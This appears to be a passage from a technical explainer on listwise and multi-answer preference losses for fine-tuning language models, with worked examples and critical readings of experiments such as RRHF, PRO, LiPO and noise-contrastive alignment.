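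$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left[\log\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{\beta\rho_j}-\beta\rho_k\right].$$

In the running example, with $\beta=1$, the exponentials of the log-ratios are the probability ratios, which are 1.2 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. Suppose a rater ranks A first, B second and C third. The probability of picking A first is 1.2/2.7 = 0.444, and the probability of then picking B over C is 1/1.5 = 0.667. The ranking has a probability of 0.444 × 0.667 = 0.296 and a loss of 1.216. At the start of training, all six orders were equally likely, so the loss was 1.792.

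The rewards that make this policy optimal, 1.182, 1 and 0.307, give the same result. Their exponentials are 3.26, 2.72 and 1.36, which are the three ratios multiplied by $Z(x)=2.72$.

### Why three pairs differ from one ranking

A developer could instead split the ranking into three pairs and add up their DPO losses. The policy gives a probability of 0.545 to A over B, 0.706 to A over C and 0.667 to B over C. The three losses sum to 1.360, compared with 1.216 for the ranking.

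Each of these probabilities is correct under the Plackett-Luce model. The mistake is to multiply them, which adding the losses does implicitly. That would be right if three people had each judged one pair independently, but the comparisons within a ranking depend on each other in two ways:

- If A beats B and B beats C, A must be ahead of C. The third comparison adds no information, but the sum of pairs still charges 0.348 for it.
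- A above B and B above C occur together less often than independence implies, because A beating B is more likely when B does badly, and B beating C is more likely when B does well. The true probability is 0.296, whereas multiplying 0.545 by 0.667 gives 0.364.

These errors partly cancel. Independent comparisons can also form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No ranking can produce a cycle, but the sum of pairs gives the two possible cycles a combined probability of 21%.

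The two losses also pull on the model differently. The next table shows how strongly each one pushes the log-probability of an answer up (positive) or down (negative):

| Answer | Full ranking | Three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.556 | 0.749 |
| B | −0.037 | −0.121 |
| C | −0.519 | −0.627 |

Both columns sum to zero, because both losses depend only on differences between log-ratios. Training with the ranking loss can therefore shift probability from every answer on the list to answers outside it, a weakness it shares with DPO.

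### How much does splitting cost?

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) studied both approaches as ways to estimate rewards. They assume that rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features of the prompt and answer. The first estimator chooses the weights that make the full rankings most probable. The second splits each ranking into all its pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback.

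Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimators converge to the true weights, with an error that falls with the square root of the number of rankings. As the data grow, the full-ranking estimator has the lower variance, so it needs fewer rankings for the same accuracy. For a finite amount of data, however, their error bound is worse for full rankings, because it grows with the square of the number of answers. They think this is probably because their proof is loose.

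The theorem doesn't give the size of the advantage, but it is easy to calculate when all the answers are equally good. Splitting then requires about 4% more rankings with three answers per prompt and 9% more with five. The figure approaches one third as the lists get longer, but Zhu and colleagues cite advice against asking people to compare more than seven items. For lists that people can realistically rank, the full-ranking loss has a modest statistical advantage, at least when the answers are close in quality.

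Splitting also has an advantage when people don't rank from the top down. Suppose a rater with the same rewards removes the worst answer first, then the worst of the rest. In the running example, the order A, B, C then has a probability of 0.285 instead of 0.296. The probability for each pair is the same under both procedures, so the pair-splitting estimator still converges to the right rewards, but the full-ranking estimator fits the wrong model.

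Accurate estimation on average isn't enough to choose good answers. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which picking the one with the highest estimated reward falls at least 0.1 short of the best on average, however many comparisons there are. The cause is an answer that the data rarely cover, whose reward may be greatly overestimated. Their remedy is to subtract more from the estimated reward where the data are thin. They see this as a justification for penalties that keep the policy near the reference model. Their proofs concern a separate reward model with fixed features, so they don't directly cover DPO, which trains the whole language model. (The LiPO study later compared ranking and pair losses on language models directly.)

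### Ranking losses without a reference model

Two methods from 2023 rank answers by the policy's own probabilities, without a reference model. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, score each answer by its average log-probability per token, $p$, and use a *hinge loss*, which is zero when a pair is in the right order and otherwise equals the gap between the two scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRHF}}=\sum_{y_i\ \text{worse than}\ y_j}\max(0,\;p_i-p_j)\;-\;\log\pi(y_{\text{best}}\mid x)$$

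The second term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the best answer. Yuan and colleagues left out the margin that hinge losses often include, because the method worked well without it and a margin takes time to tune.

The lack of a reference model changes what the model learns. Suppose each answer in the running example is a single token. The reference model already gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so if a rater ranks them A, B, C, the hinge part is zero from the start and the model only learns to imitate A. The ranking form of DPO starts with a loss of 1.792 on the same data, because it depends on how far each probability has changed since training began.

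Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF on Anthropic-HH. They gave each prompt six answers, two from the dataset and four from the starting model, and a reward model ranked them. With Alpaca, an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, RRHF and PPO both reached an average reward of −1.03, up from −1.18. A different way of sampling the four answers raised RRHF to −0.96, about the same as the −0.97 Alpaca reached when the reward model picked the best of four answers. In a human comparison, RRHF won 27% of the time and PPO 25%, and the rest were ties.

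RRHF therefore seems to match PPO while keeping one model in memory during training instead of four. But the same reward model ranked the training answers and scored the results, so the reward figures mainly measure how well each method raised that model's scores. The human comparison is better evidence that the two methods perform equally well.

*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), which puts RRHF's average log-probabilities into the Plackett-Luce formula. PRO also adds supervised fine-tuning on the best answer and gives this term more weight when the ranking is longer. Unlike the hinge loss, PRO keeps widening the gaps between scores after the order is right.

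When scores are available, PRO can also account for how much better one answer is than another. At each stage, it multiplies each remaining answer's average log-probability by the gap between that answer's score and the winner's, and the winner's own log-probability by the largest of those gaps. Training then pushes much worse answers down strongly and barely lowers those that are almost as good as the winner. Song and colleagues report that this helps most when they leave out the supervised part.

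They trained the original 7-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic-HH, first with the dataset's pairs and then with a third answer from Alpaca or ChatGPT. One reward model ordered the longer lists and a different one scored the results on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Training data | DPO | RRHF | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 52.8 | 52.3 | 55.4 |
| With a third answer from Alpaca | 59.3 | 55.4 | 58.7 |
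| With a third answer from ChatGPT | 64.1 | 63.1 | 68.0 |

Song and colleagues credit longer rankings for much of PRO's improvement, but these results don't separate the ranking loss from the better data. DPO also gained 11 points from the ChatGPT answers. PRO led by 2.6 points on the original pairs, where there is no ranking to exploit, and trailed slightly with Alpaca's answers. Its largest lead came with the ChatGPT answers, which its supervised part would have taught it to imitate whenever they ranked first. (ChatGPT itself scored 68.5.)

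### One good answer against many bad ones

Sometimes the rater identifies the best answer but doesn't order the others. The Plackett-Luce model handles this by keeping only its first choice:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{\beta\rho_{\text{good}}}}{e^{\beta\rho_{\text{good}}}+\sum_i e^{\beta\rho_{\text{bad},i}}}$$

If we know only that A is best, the probability of that choice is 0.444 and the loss is 0.811. The probabilities of the two possible rankings, A, B, C (0.296) and A, C, B (0.148), also add up to 0.444.

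*STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss to teach models to follow instructions with many requirements, such as an encouraging tone or valid JSON output. Its dataset has about 31,000 instructions in Chinese and English, with an average of 7.8 requirements each. In the first stage of training, the loss covers only the subjective requirements. It compares each good answer with three bad ones, which a language model wrote from altered versions of the instruction: one with half of the subjective requirements removed, one with all of them removed, and one with their meaning reversed. In the second stage, the model learns the checkable requirements through GRPO.

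Hong and colleagues compared three bad answers with one. On IFBench, a benchmark whose requirements differ substantially from the training data, the share of prompts with every requirement met rose as follows:

| Model | One bad answer | Three bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, first stage only | 34.0 | 38.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, first stage only | 31.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, both stages | 42.2 | 44.2 |
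| Tulu 3 8B, both stages | 48.3 | 50.3 |

Each figure comes from a single run, but the direction was the same on the other two benchmarks. The comparison doesn't show whether the loss or the additional text helped. A comparison with a model trained with DPO on three separate pairs per instruction would help separate the two, because its training data would include the same bad answers.

Hong and colleagues also argue that more bad answers help because the loss is a standard one in contrastive learning, where more negative examples tighten a bound on mutual information. That bound assumes the negatives are random draws unrelated to the prompt, whereas their bad answers are deliberate near misses. The way they made the bad answers suggests an order. An answer that ignores half the requirements is probably better than one that ignores them all, and an answer that does the opposite is probably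 the worst. A full ranking loss could have used this order.

### DPO as a ranking of two

The ranking view also connects DPO to online reinforcement learning. In *Follow the Winners*, de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026) study *critic-free* fine-tuning, which omits the second network that PPO uses to predict scores. They treat a batch of the model's attempts as a list and consider the probability of the full ranking or of the winner alone.

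For DPO, they give each attempt a weight of $e^{\rho/\beta}$ and apply the Plackett-Luce model. With two attempts, the probability that the first wins is

$$\frac{e^{\rho_1/\beta}}{e^{\rho_1/\beta}+e^{\rho_2/\beta}}=\sigma\left(\frac{\rho_1-\rho_2}{\beta}\right),$$

which is DPO's probability with $1/\beta$ in place of $\beta$. GRPO comes from a model that picks one winner from the batch, with each attempt weighted by the exponential of its score. The exact baseline is then the logarithm of the summed weights. Replacing it with the mean score, which is a looser bound, gives GRPO's baseline.

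This difference affects how the methods respond to noisy scores. DPO uses only the order of two attempts, so an unusually large gap between their scores counts no more than a small one, whereas GRPO uses the size of the scores. On a simple artificial task with occasional extreme rewards, GRPO became unstable and failed to find the best option, while DPO remained stable.

### Ties and mistakes in the ranking

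The Plackett-Luce model allows for some inconsistency, because every order has a positive probability and two answers with similar rewards often swap places. But it has no outcome for a tie. If A and B tie ahead of C, the developer can treat their order as unknown and add the probabilities of the two compatible rankings, which gives 0.558 and a loss of 0.584. This loss pushes A's log-probability up by 0.225 and B's by 0.275, so it narrows the gap between them only slightly. If the developer breaks ties at random instead, the two orders balance out over many examples and pull the implied rewards of A and B towards each other about twice as strongly. Random tie-breaking is the better choice if a tie means that the rater found the answers equally good.

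Outright mistakes are more damaging. If the rater in the running example had submitted the order C, B, A by mistake, its probability would be 0.084 and its loss 2.475, about twice the loss for the intended order. As with DPO, the loss on a mistaken ranking has no upper limit as the model grows more confident in the intended order.

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, prepare for such mistakes by training against the worst plausible label. They imagine an adversary who can move a share $\eta$ of the label's probability from the observed ranking to any other. (They call this share $\rho$.) The adversary would choose the ranking with the highest loss, so the robust loss is

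$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=(1-\eta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\text{observed ranking})+\eta\,\max_{\text{rankings}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}.$$

Wu and colleagues prove that the worst ranking always lists the answers from the lowest implied reward to the highest, so the computer can find the maximum by sorting the answers rather than checking every possible order, of which there are 3.6 million for ten answers. In the running example, the worst ranking is C, B, A. With $\eta=0.05$, the robust loss for A, B, C is 0.95 × 1.216 + 0.05 × 2.475 = 1.279.

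The extra term discourages overconfidence. With two answers and $\eta=0.05$, the robust loss stops falling as the gap widens once the winner's probability reaches 95%, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling. But the robust loss doesn't reduce the influence of a label that completely contradicts the model. If the rater submits C, B, A, the observed ranking is the worst one, so the robust loss is 2.475, the same as the ordinary loss. KTO's flat curve would give such labels less weight, while this method protects the model only by limiting its confidence on other examples.

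Wu and colleagues also prove two results about optimisation for policies whose unnormalised log-probabilities are linear in their parameters. If the lists are fixed in advance, the loss is convex, so training can approach the global minimum, and halving the remaining error takes about four times as many samples. If the current policy generates the lists, they prove only that training approaches a point where the loss is nearly flat. Neither result shows that minimising the robust loss gives a better model, and real language models don't have this linear form.

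For the offline experiments, they trained Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback, which has four answers per prompt, and corrupted some of the training rankings. A "near-tie" error swapped the two neighbours with the closest scores. A "top-rank" error moved a lower-ranked answer to first place. The table shows how well each model's ranking matched clean test rankings, measured by Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 on average for unrelated ones:

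| Model and training labels | DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, $\eta=0.05$ | Robust, $\eta=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, clean | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.284 |
| 0.6B, near-tie error in every ranking | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.246 |
| 0.6B, top-rank error in every ranking | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| 8B, clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| 8B, near-tie error in every ranking | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
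| 8B, top-rank error in every ranking | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

With $\eta=0.05$, the robust loss beat the ordinary ranking loss in all eight corrupted settings that Wu and colleagues tested (the table leaves out those with errors in 40% of rankings), but did slightly worse on clean labels. With $\eta=0.10$, it did worse than the ordinary loss in seven of the eight. In practice $\eta$ is a setting to tune, which Wu and colleagues list as a limitation. It does not measure how unreliable the labels are, because if it did, the larger value should have done better when every ranking was wrong.

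DPO collapsed under top-rank errors partly because it used so little of each ranking. It trained on one chosen and one rejected answer, and these errors made the chosen one wrong every time. The ranking losses still used the order of the remaining answers. DPO on all six pairs would have used that order too, so the table doesn't show that the Plackett-Luce loss is better than splitting the ranking into pairs.

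In the online experiments, the model wrote its own answers and a reward model ranked them. Longer lists alone didn't help: the reward model preferred the 8-billion-parameter model's answers to the starting model's 65.6% of the time after training on lists of four, and 67.2% after training on pairs. With the robust loss ($\eta=0.05$), the figures rose to 71.9% for lists and 69.5% for pairs. Wu and colleagues conclude that robustness makes longer lists useful, because a reward model makes more mistakes when ordering four answers. The figures fit this explanation, since the robust loss added 6.3 points for lists and only 2.3 for pairs. But the percentages are consistent with a test set of 256 prompts, and in a set of that size the final advantage of lists over pairs would be six prompts.

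## Do losses that weight pairs by their place in the list do better?

The Plackett-Luce loss uses the order of the answers but ignores how far apart they are in quality. Research on search engines has produced losses that use both, and Liu, Qin and colleagues tested several of them on language models in *LiPO* (2024). The best one improved slightly on DPO, but later tests on newer models have only partly reproduced the gain. Using more answers per prompt has helped more than any particular weighting.

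### Discounted cumulative gain

Search results differ in how useful they are, and people rarely read past the first few. The usual measure of a results list, *discounted cumulative gain* (DCG), takes account of both. If $\psi_i$ is the label of item $i$, with higher numbers for better items, and $k_i$ is its position in the list, then

$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_i\frac{2^{\psi_i}-1}{\log(1+k_i)}.$$

The numerator is the item's *gain*, and the denominator is the *discount*. With natural logarithms, the discount is 0.693 in first place, 1.099 in second and 1.386 in third.

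For a language model, the items are the answers to one prompt, ranked by their implied rewards. In the running example, with $\beta=1$, A ranks first with an implied reward of 0.182, B second with 0 and C third with −0.693. Suppose their labels are 1, 0.5 and 0. The gains are then 1, 0.414 and 0, and the DCG is 1.820, the highest possible with these labels. Swapping A and C would lower it to 1.098, but swapping B and C would lower it only to 1.741.

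### The lambda weight

DCG can't be the training loss itself, because it changes only when two answers swap places and its gradient is zero everywhere else. The *lambda loss* gets around this by starting from DPO on all pairs. It multiplies each pair's loss by the amount DCG would change if the two answers swapped places. With $s_i$ for the implied reward of answer $i$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda}=\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\Delta_{ij}\,\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big),\qquad \Delta_{ij}=\big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+k_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+k_j)}\right|.$$

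| Pair | Difference in gain | Difference in 1/discount | Lambda weight | DPO loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.586 | 0.532 | 0.312 | 0.606 | 0.189 |
| A over C | 1 | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.348 | 0.251 |
| B over C | 0.414 | 0.189 | 0.078 | 0.405 | 0.032 |

The weighted losses sum to 0.472. Together they push A's log-probability up by 0.354, B's down by 0.116 and C's down by 0.238. B gets a third of the downward push, compared with a sixth when all pairs count equally, because the loss puts the most weight on which answer comes first.

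The positions come from the model's implied rewards, so the weights change during training. If the model had put C first and A last, the weight would be 0.111 for A over B and 0.221 for B over C. The second pair would get more weight because it would now involve first place.

The weights also depend on the size of the labels. Liu and colleagues give the example of two lists, one with labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The Plackett-Luce loss treats them identically. When the answers are in the right order, the lambda weight for the best answer over the worst is 0.706 in the first list and 0.014 in the second, and a pair with equal labels has a weight of zero. As with the confidence weight for images, the labels only scale how strongly the loss pushes two answers apart and don't set a target for the gap between them.

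The position discount may not suit a chatbot, whose user normally sees one answer rather than the whole list that someone searching the web sees. Which answer the user sees depends on its probability, but the loss orders answers by how much training has changed their probabilities. So an answer can be first in that order and still be the one the model is least likely to write. Concentrating on the top of the list may help in practice, but the theory behind preference tuning doesn't require this particular discount.

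### The LiPO experiments

Liu and colleagues used Reddit TL;DR, where the task is to summarise forum posts, and the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH, a dialogue dataset. They fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model on good answers and had it write eight answers to each prompt. An 11-billion-parameter reward model then compared every pair of answers to a prompt, and each answer's label was its average probability of winning. The reward model agreed with people on only 73% of the summary comparisons and 70% of the dialogue ones.

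Every loss trained on the same lists with $\beta=0.05$. The language model PaLM 2 then compared each trained model's answers with the dataset's target answers. These are the win rates in per cent:

| Loss | Reddit TL;DR | Anthropic-HH |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise squared error | 39.94 | 21.97 |
| Pointwise sigmoid | 49.28 | 25.72 |
| Softmax | 58.60 | 28.87 |
| Hinge loss on all pairs | 67.16 | 42.07 |
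| DPO on all pairs | 67.09 | 44.80 |
| Plackett-Luce | 67.13 | 43.25 |
| Lambda loss | 68.26 | 47.90 |

Each figure has a 95% margin of error of about one point. On TL;DR, the lambda loss led DPO by 1.2 points, which is within the error bars, as are its leads over the Plackett-Luce and hinge losses. All four were far ahead of the other three. On Anthropic-HH, the lambda loss led DPO by 3.1 points, which exceeds the error bars. Its leads on both datasets also exceeded the error bars when the reward model was the judge, but that model had labelled the training answers.

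With an 11-billion-parameter T5 model, the lambda loss scored 83.8% on TL;DR and 69.8% on Anthropic-HH. DPO scored 82.4% and 68.8%, and the error bars overlap on both datasets.

The human evaluation looks more decisive. Mechanical Turk workers saw one answer from each of three small models and picked the best. On TL;DR they chose the lambda model's summary 40% of the time, DPO's 19% and Plackett-Luce's 16%, with no clear preference in the rest. On Anthropic-HH the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%.

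A three-way vote can exaggerate a lead, though. DPO and Plackett-Luce both use only the order of the answers, so they may have produced similar summaries and split the votes of people who liked that kind. The same workers also rated each summary out of five, and the averages were much closer, at 3.80 for the lambda loss, 3.63 for DPO and 3.67 for Plackett-Luce. With the larger model, the lead in votes on TL;DR shrank to two points, with shares of 27%, 25% and 19%.

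Another test used rankings from people instead of a reward model, on 2,600 OpenAssistant prompts with three ranked answers each. Rankings don't show how much better one answer is than another, so every list had the same labels (0.83, 0.5 and 0.17). The judged win rates were 27.1% for the lambda loss, 25.5% for DPO and 23.5% for Plackett-Luce. There were only 155 test prompts, so the lead over DPO amounts to two or three prompts.

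### Did lists beat pairs?

Liu and colleagues varied the number of answers per prompt on TL;DR and found that most losses did better with more than two. Only the lambda loss kept improving reliably as the lists grew to eight answers. DPO improved too, so a developer can get much of the benefit of longer lists without a listwise loss.

The main comparison is weak evidence that training on lists beats training on pairs, because DPO was trained on all 28 pairs that eight answers can form, and the lambda loss is a weighted sum over those same pairs. The experiment therefore tests whether some pairs should count more than others. The Plackett-Luce loss, which treats the ranking as a whole, did no better than DPO. (Liu and colleagues equate this loss with PRO, but their version lacks PRO's supervised term.) Replacing either the gain or the discount part of the lambda weight with a constant gave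 worse results on both datasets, which supports the weighting, at least for small T5 models.

The pointwise losses have no baseline for the prompt, which explains their poor results more simply than a lack of comparisons does. They fit each answer's implied reward directly to its label. The squared error pushes an answer with the average label of 0.5 towards an implied reward of 0.5. With $\beta=0.05$ that means a log-ratio of 10, so the typical answer would have to become 22,000 times as probable. But the model being trained had written these answers, and its typical answers can't all become that much more probable, because probabilities must sum to one.

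The sigmoid loss is more reasonable, since its target for a label of 0.5 is a log-ratio of zero. But a label of 0.75 requires a log-ratio of 22, which means the answer must become more than three billion times as likely. Liu and colleagues sampled in a way that favoured likelier answers, which reduces this problem somewhat. They conclude that preference information is critical, but their result shows only that these targets don't work without a baseline. They didn't test a baseline such as BCO's reward shift.

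### Softmax targets

The softmax loss comes from ListNet, an older method for ranking search results. It turns the labels into shares that sum to one and trains the model to match them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{softmax}}=-\sum_i t_i\,\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad t_i=\frac{\psi_i}{\sum_j\psi_j}$$

In the running example, the labels give target shares of 0.667, 0.333 and 0. The model's shares are 0.444, 0.370 and 0.185, so the loss is 0.872.

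Liu and colleagues say the loss scored low because it works best when most labels are zero, as with clicks on search results. In their lists, every answer had a substantial label. The eight labels always averaged 0.5, so an average answer had a target share of 12.5%. Even an answer certain to beat the other seven had a label of only 0.94 and a share of 23%. These targets trained the model to prefer that answer to an average one with a probability of 65%, however confident the reward model was.

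Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, use the same loss with better targets. Imagine that one answer in a list comes from the optimal policy and the rest come from the reference model. If $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ is the strength of the KL penalty, the probability that answer $i$ is the one from the optimal policy is

$$t_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}.$$

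The reference probabilities and $Z(x)$ cancel. With $\alpha=1$ and the rewards that make the running example's policy optimal (1.182, 1 and 0.307), the targets are 0.444, 0.370 and 0.185. These equal the policy's shares, so the loss leaves the policy unchanged.

The exponential also puts much more of the target on the best answer. Suppose four answers have ratings of 9, 7, 6 and 3 out of ten. With $\alpha=1$, their target shares are 84%, 11%, 4% and 0.2%, whereas dividing each rating by the total gives 36%, 28%, 24% and 12%. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the best answer's share approaches 100%, and with two answers the loss becomes DPO. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) fits the same kind of shares to a distribution of human preferences over the list.

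### Noise-contrastive alignment

Chen and colleagues call this version of the loss InfoNCA. Like DPO's loss, it can fall while the best answer becomes less probable. Their second loss, NCA, prevents this by considering answers one at a time. It trains a classifier to tell whether an answer came from the optimal policy or the reference model. For a list of $K$ answers,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}}=-\sum_i\Big[t_i\log\sigma(s_i)+\frac1K\log\sigma(-s_i)\Big].$$

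The first term pushes each answer up in proportion to its share, and the second pushes all answers down equally. The loss is lowest when $s_i=\log(K\,t_i)$, so an answer should gain probability only if its share is above average. NCA is therefore a pointwise loss, but unlike LiPO's pointwise losses, it has a baseline, estimated from the other answers in the list.

The estimate isn't exact. In the running example, the loss is lowest at implied rewards of 0.288, 0.105 and −0.588. These are all 0.105 higher than the optimal ones because the list counts the three answers equally, although the reference model writes A most often.

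Chen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, where each prompt has four answers with ratings from GPT-4. InfoNCA scored 7.63 out of ten on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades, and had a win rate of 92.4% on AlpacaEval. DPO on all six pairs of answers scored 7.38 and 90.3%. This is the opposite of LiPO's result for softmax. The sharper targets are a likely reason, though the models and data also differed. AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so the two-point lead there could be due to chance.

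They also kept the best answer to each prompt and varied how many worse ones came with it. Increasing the number of worse answers from one to three raised the average score across both losses and both tests from 81.9 to 83.5 (with MT-Bench rescaled to 100). Worse answers can therefore be worth keeping, even when a developer already has the best one.

NCA had its clearest success on a dataset of paired solutions to reasoning problems. Training on this dataset with DPO lowered Mixtral 8×7B's average score across eight tests from 56.3 to 50.1, while NCA raised it to 57.9. With Mistral 7B, DPO raised the average from 24.5 to 25.5 and NCA raised it to 35.7. Chen and colleagues suggest that NCA does better because it stops correct solutions from losing probability. If so, the improvement comes from the baseline, since the dataset had no lists longer than a pair.

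### Training on the ranking metric itself

Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, train directly on a smooth version of the metric. They first divide DCG by its highest possible value, which gives *normalised* DCG (NDCG), equal to 1 for a perfect order. Then they replace each answer's position with a set of probabilities. For $n$ answers, a method called NeuralSort gives answer $j$ the following probability of being in place $i$:

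$$\hat P_{ij}\propto\exp\left(\frac{(n+1-2i)\,s_j-\sum_m|s_j-s_m|}{T}\right)$$

The temperature $T$ controls how closely this approximates a real sort. A further step rescales the table so that every row and column sums to one. The smoothed metric then gives each place the average gain of the answers that might occupy it.

In the running example, with $T=1$, A has a 52% chance of first place, B 40% and C 7%. The smoothed NDCG is 0.886, up from 0.796 at the start of training, when every answer was equally likely to be in every place. Training on the smoothed NDCG would still widen the gaps, whereas the true NDCG is already 1 and cannot improve.

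NDCG always lies between 0 and 1, so this loss is bounded, and its gradient shrinks at both extremes, much as KTO's does. Zhao and colleagues found that closer approximations to NDCG tended to give worse models, which they attribute partly to regions where the gradient vanishes. This finding weakens the case that the method works because NDCG is the right target.

Their data had eight answers per prompt, labelled by a reward model. The table gives win rates against the starting model, judged by a second reward model and by GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. The Mistral results come from the first version of the paper, Zhao, Wang and Yin's *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (2024).

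| Loss | Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval | Mistral 7B, reward model | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 73.0 | 59.6 | 85.3 | 82.8 |
| Plackett-Luce | 72.5 | 59.8 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| Lambda loss | 71.8 | 60.4 | 85.1 | 86.1 |
| Permutative Preference Alignment | 74.3 | 61.3 | 85.0 | 87.5 |

The lambda loss did slightly worse than DPO according to the reward model but better on AlpacaEval. The same was true for a Qwen2 model with 500 million parameters. Permutative Preference Alignment did best in three of the four columns, but its leads over DPO are small enough to be due to chance, except for its 4.7-point lead with Mistral on AlpacaEval.

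In a human evaluation, people preferred its answers over DPO's in 55% of comparisons and over the lambda loss's in 54%. The evaluation had 300 comparisons across three match-ups. If each match-up had about 100, the margin of error is around ten points, so neither result is clearly different from an even split.

The number of answers used mattered far more than the choice of loss. When DPO used only the best and worst answer to each prompt, Mistral scored 71.9% with the reward model and 74.8% on AlpacaEval. Comparing the best answer with each of the other seven raised these scores to 84.4% and 86.7%, about as good as using all 28 pairs. Those runs used a different $\beta$, but the gap is much larger than any between the losses for full lists.

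Zhao and colleagues also replaced the gain $2^{\psi}-1$ with the label $\psi$ and found little change. The two formulas differ by at most 0.09 when labels lie between 0 and 1, so this result doesn't show that the size of the labels is unimportant. *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes another method based on NDCG. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), this method also adjusts the margin between preferred and non-preferred answers depending on their positions.

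### Lists with ties

Many lists have no strict order because some answers tie. If a developer runs eight programs against a set of tests, several may pass and the rest fail. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) proposes a loss for such lists, called GraphDPO. It groups tied answers and applies the Plackett-Luce choice to each answer and all those strictly worse than it.

If A and B pass and C fails, GraphDPO compares A only with C and B only with C, so nothing pushes A and B apart. In the running example, the losses for A and B are 0.348 and 0.405, which GraphDPO averages to 0.377. When there are no ties, GraphDPO's loss is the ordinary Plackett-Luce loss divided by the number of choices.

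*Beyond Pairs* reports that GraphDPO outperforms DPO and listwise losses on two mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark. The method can insert a verified solution at the top of each list and give it extra weight early in training, so some of the improvement may come from these inserted solutions rather than from the handling of ties. The paper's criticism of forced orderings applies less to the lambda loss and to DPO on all pairs, because both skip pairs with equal labels.

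## Which policy does each assumption about people lead to?

When people disagree about two answers, the way the loss treats that disagreement determines how often the trained model gives each one. With the same labels, one loss can train the model to give the less popular answer most of the time, and another almost never.

### One question, two answers

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a user who asks for a drink suggestion, which the model can answer with coffee ($a$) or tea ($b$). The reference model suggests coffee with probability 0.2 and tea with probability 0.8, while 60% of people prefer coffee. Splits like this are realistic. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 37% and 23% from two earlier projects with trained labellers.

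DPO's loss on this prompt is $-0.6\log\sigma(u)-0.4\log\sigma(-u)$, where $u$ is coffee's implied reward minus tea's. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(u)=0.6$, which means $u=\log 1.5=0.405$. Since $u$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}=\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}\times\frac{0.2}{0.8}.$$

With $\beta=1$, coffee ends up with a probability of 0.273. With $\beta=0.1$, it ends up with 0.935.

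The target of both DDRO and RDRO is the distribution of approved answers. Suppose 60% of people approve of coffee and 40% approve of tea, and all the labelled answers come from the reference model, which answers coffee 20% of the time and tea 80%. Approved coffee then makes up 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 of the answers and approved tea 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so coffee's share of the approved answers is 0.12/0.44 = 0.273. DPO at $\beta=1$ gives the same share because it also multiplies the reference model's odds of coffee over tea by 1.5.

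For KTO, we split each comparison into a good label for the winner and a bad label for the loser, so 60% of coffee's labels are good and 40% of tea's are. If good and bad labels have equal weight, the upward pushes on coffee's probability outweigh the downward ones at every step, and the reverse is true for tea. The pushes never balance, and since there are only two answers, coffee's probability tends to 1. This conclusion follows from the sign of the gradient, and a real training run would stop before the probability reached 1.

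At the usual $\beta$, BCO's policy is closer to KTO's than to DPO's. On these labels, BCO's reward shift is halfway between the two implied rewards, and it fits each answer to that answer's own approval rate. Coffee's reward is 0.405 above the midpoint and tea's is 0.405 below, so the gap is twice DPO's. DRO, the squared-error method for scores, produces a smaller gap. If approval scores 1 and disapproval 0, DRO fits the average scores of 0.6 and 0.4, which are 0.2 apart.

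| Loss | Coffee's probability, $\beta=1$ | Coffee's probability, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| DRO, approval scored 1 or 0 | 0.234 | 0.649 |
| DPO | 0.273 | 0.935 |
| BCO | 0.360 | 0.999 |
| DDRO and RDRO (target has no $\beta$) | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| KTO, equal weights | tends to 1 | tends to 1 |

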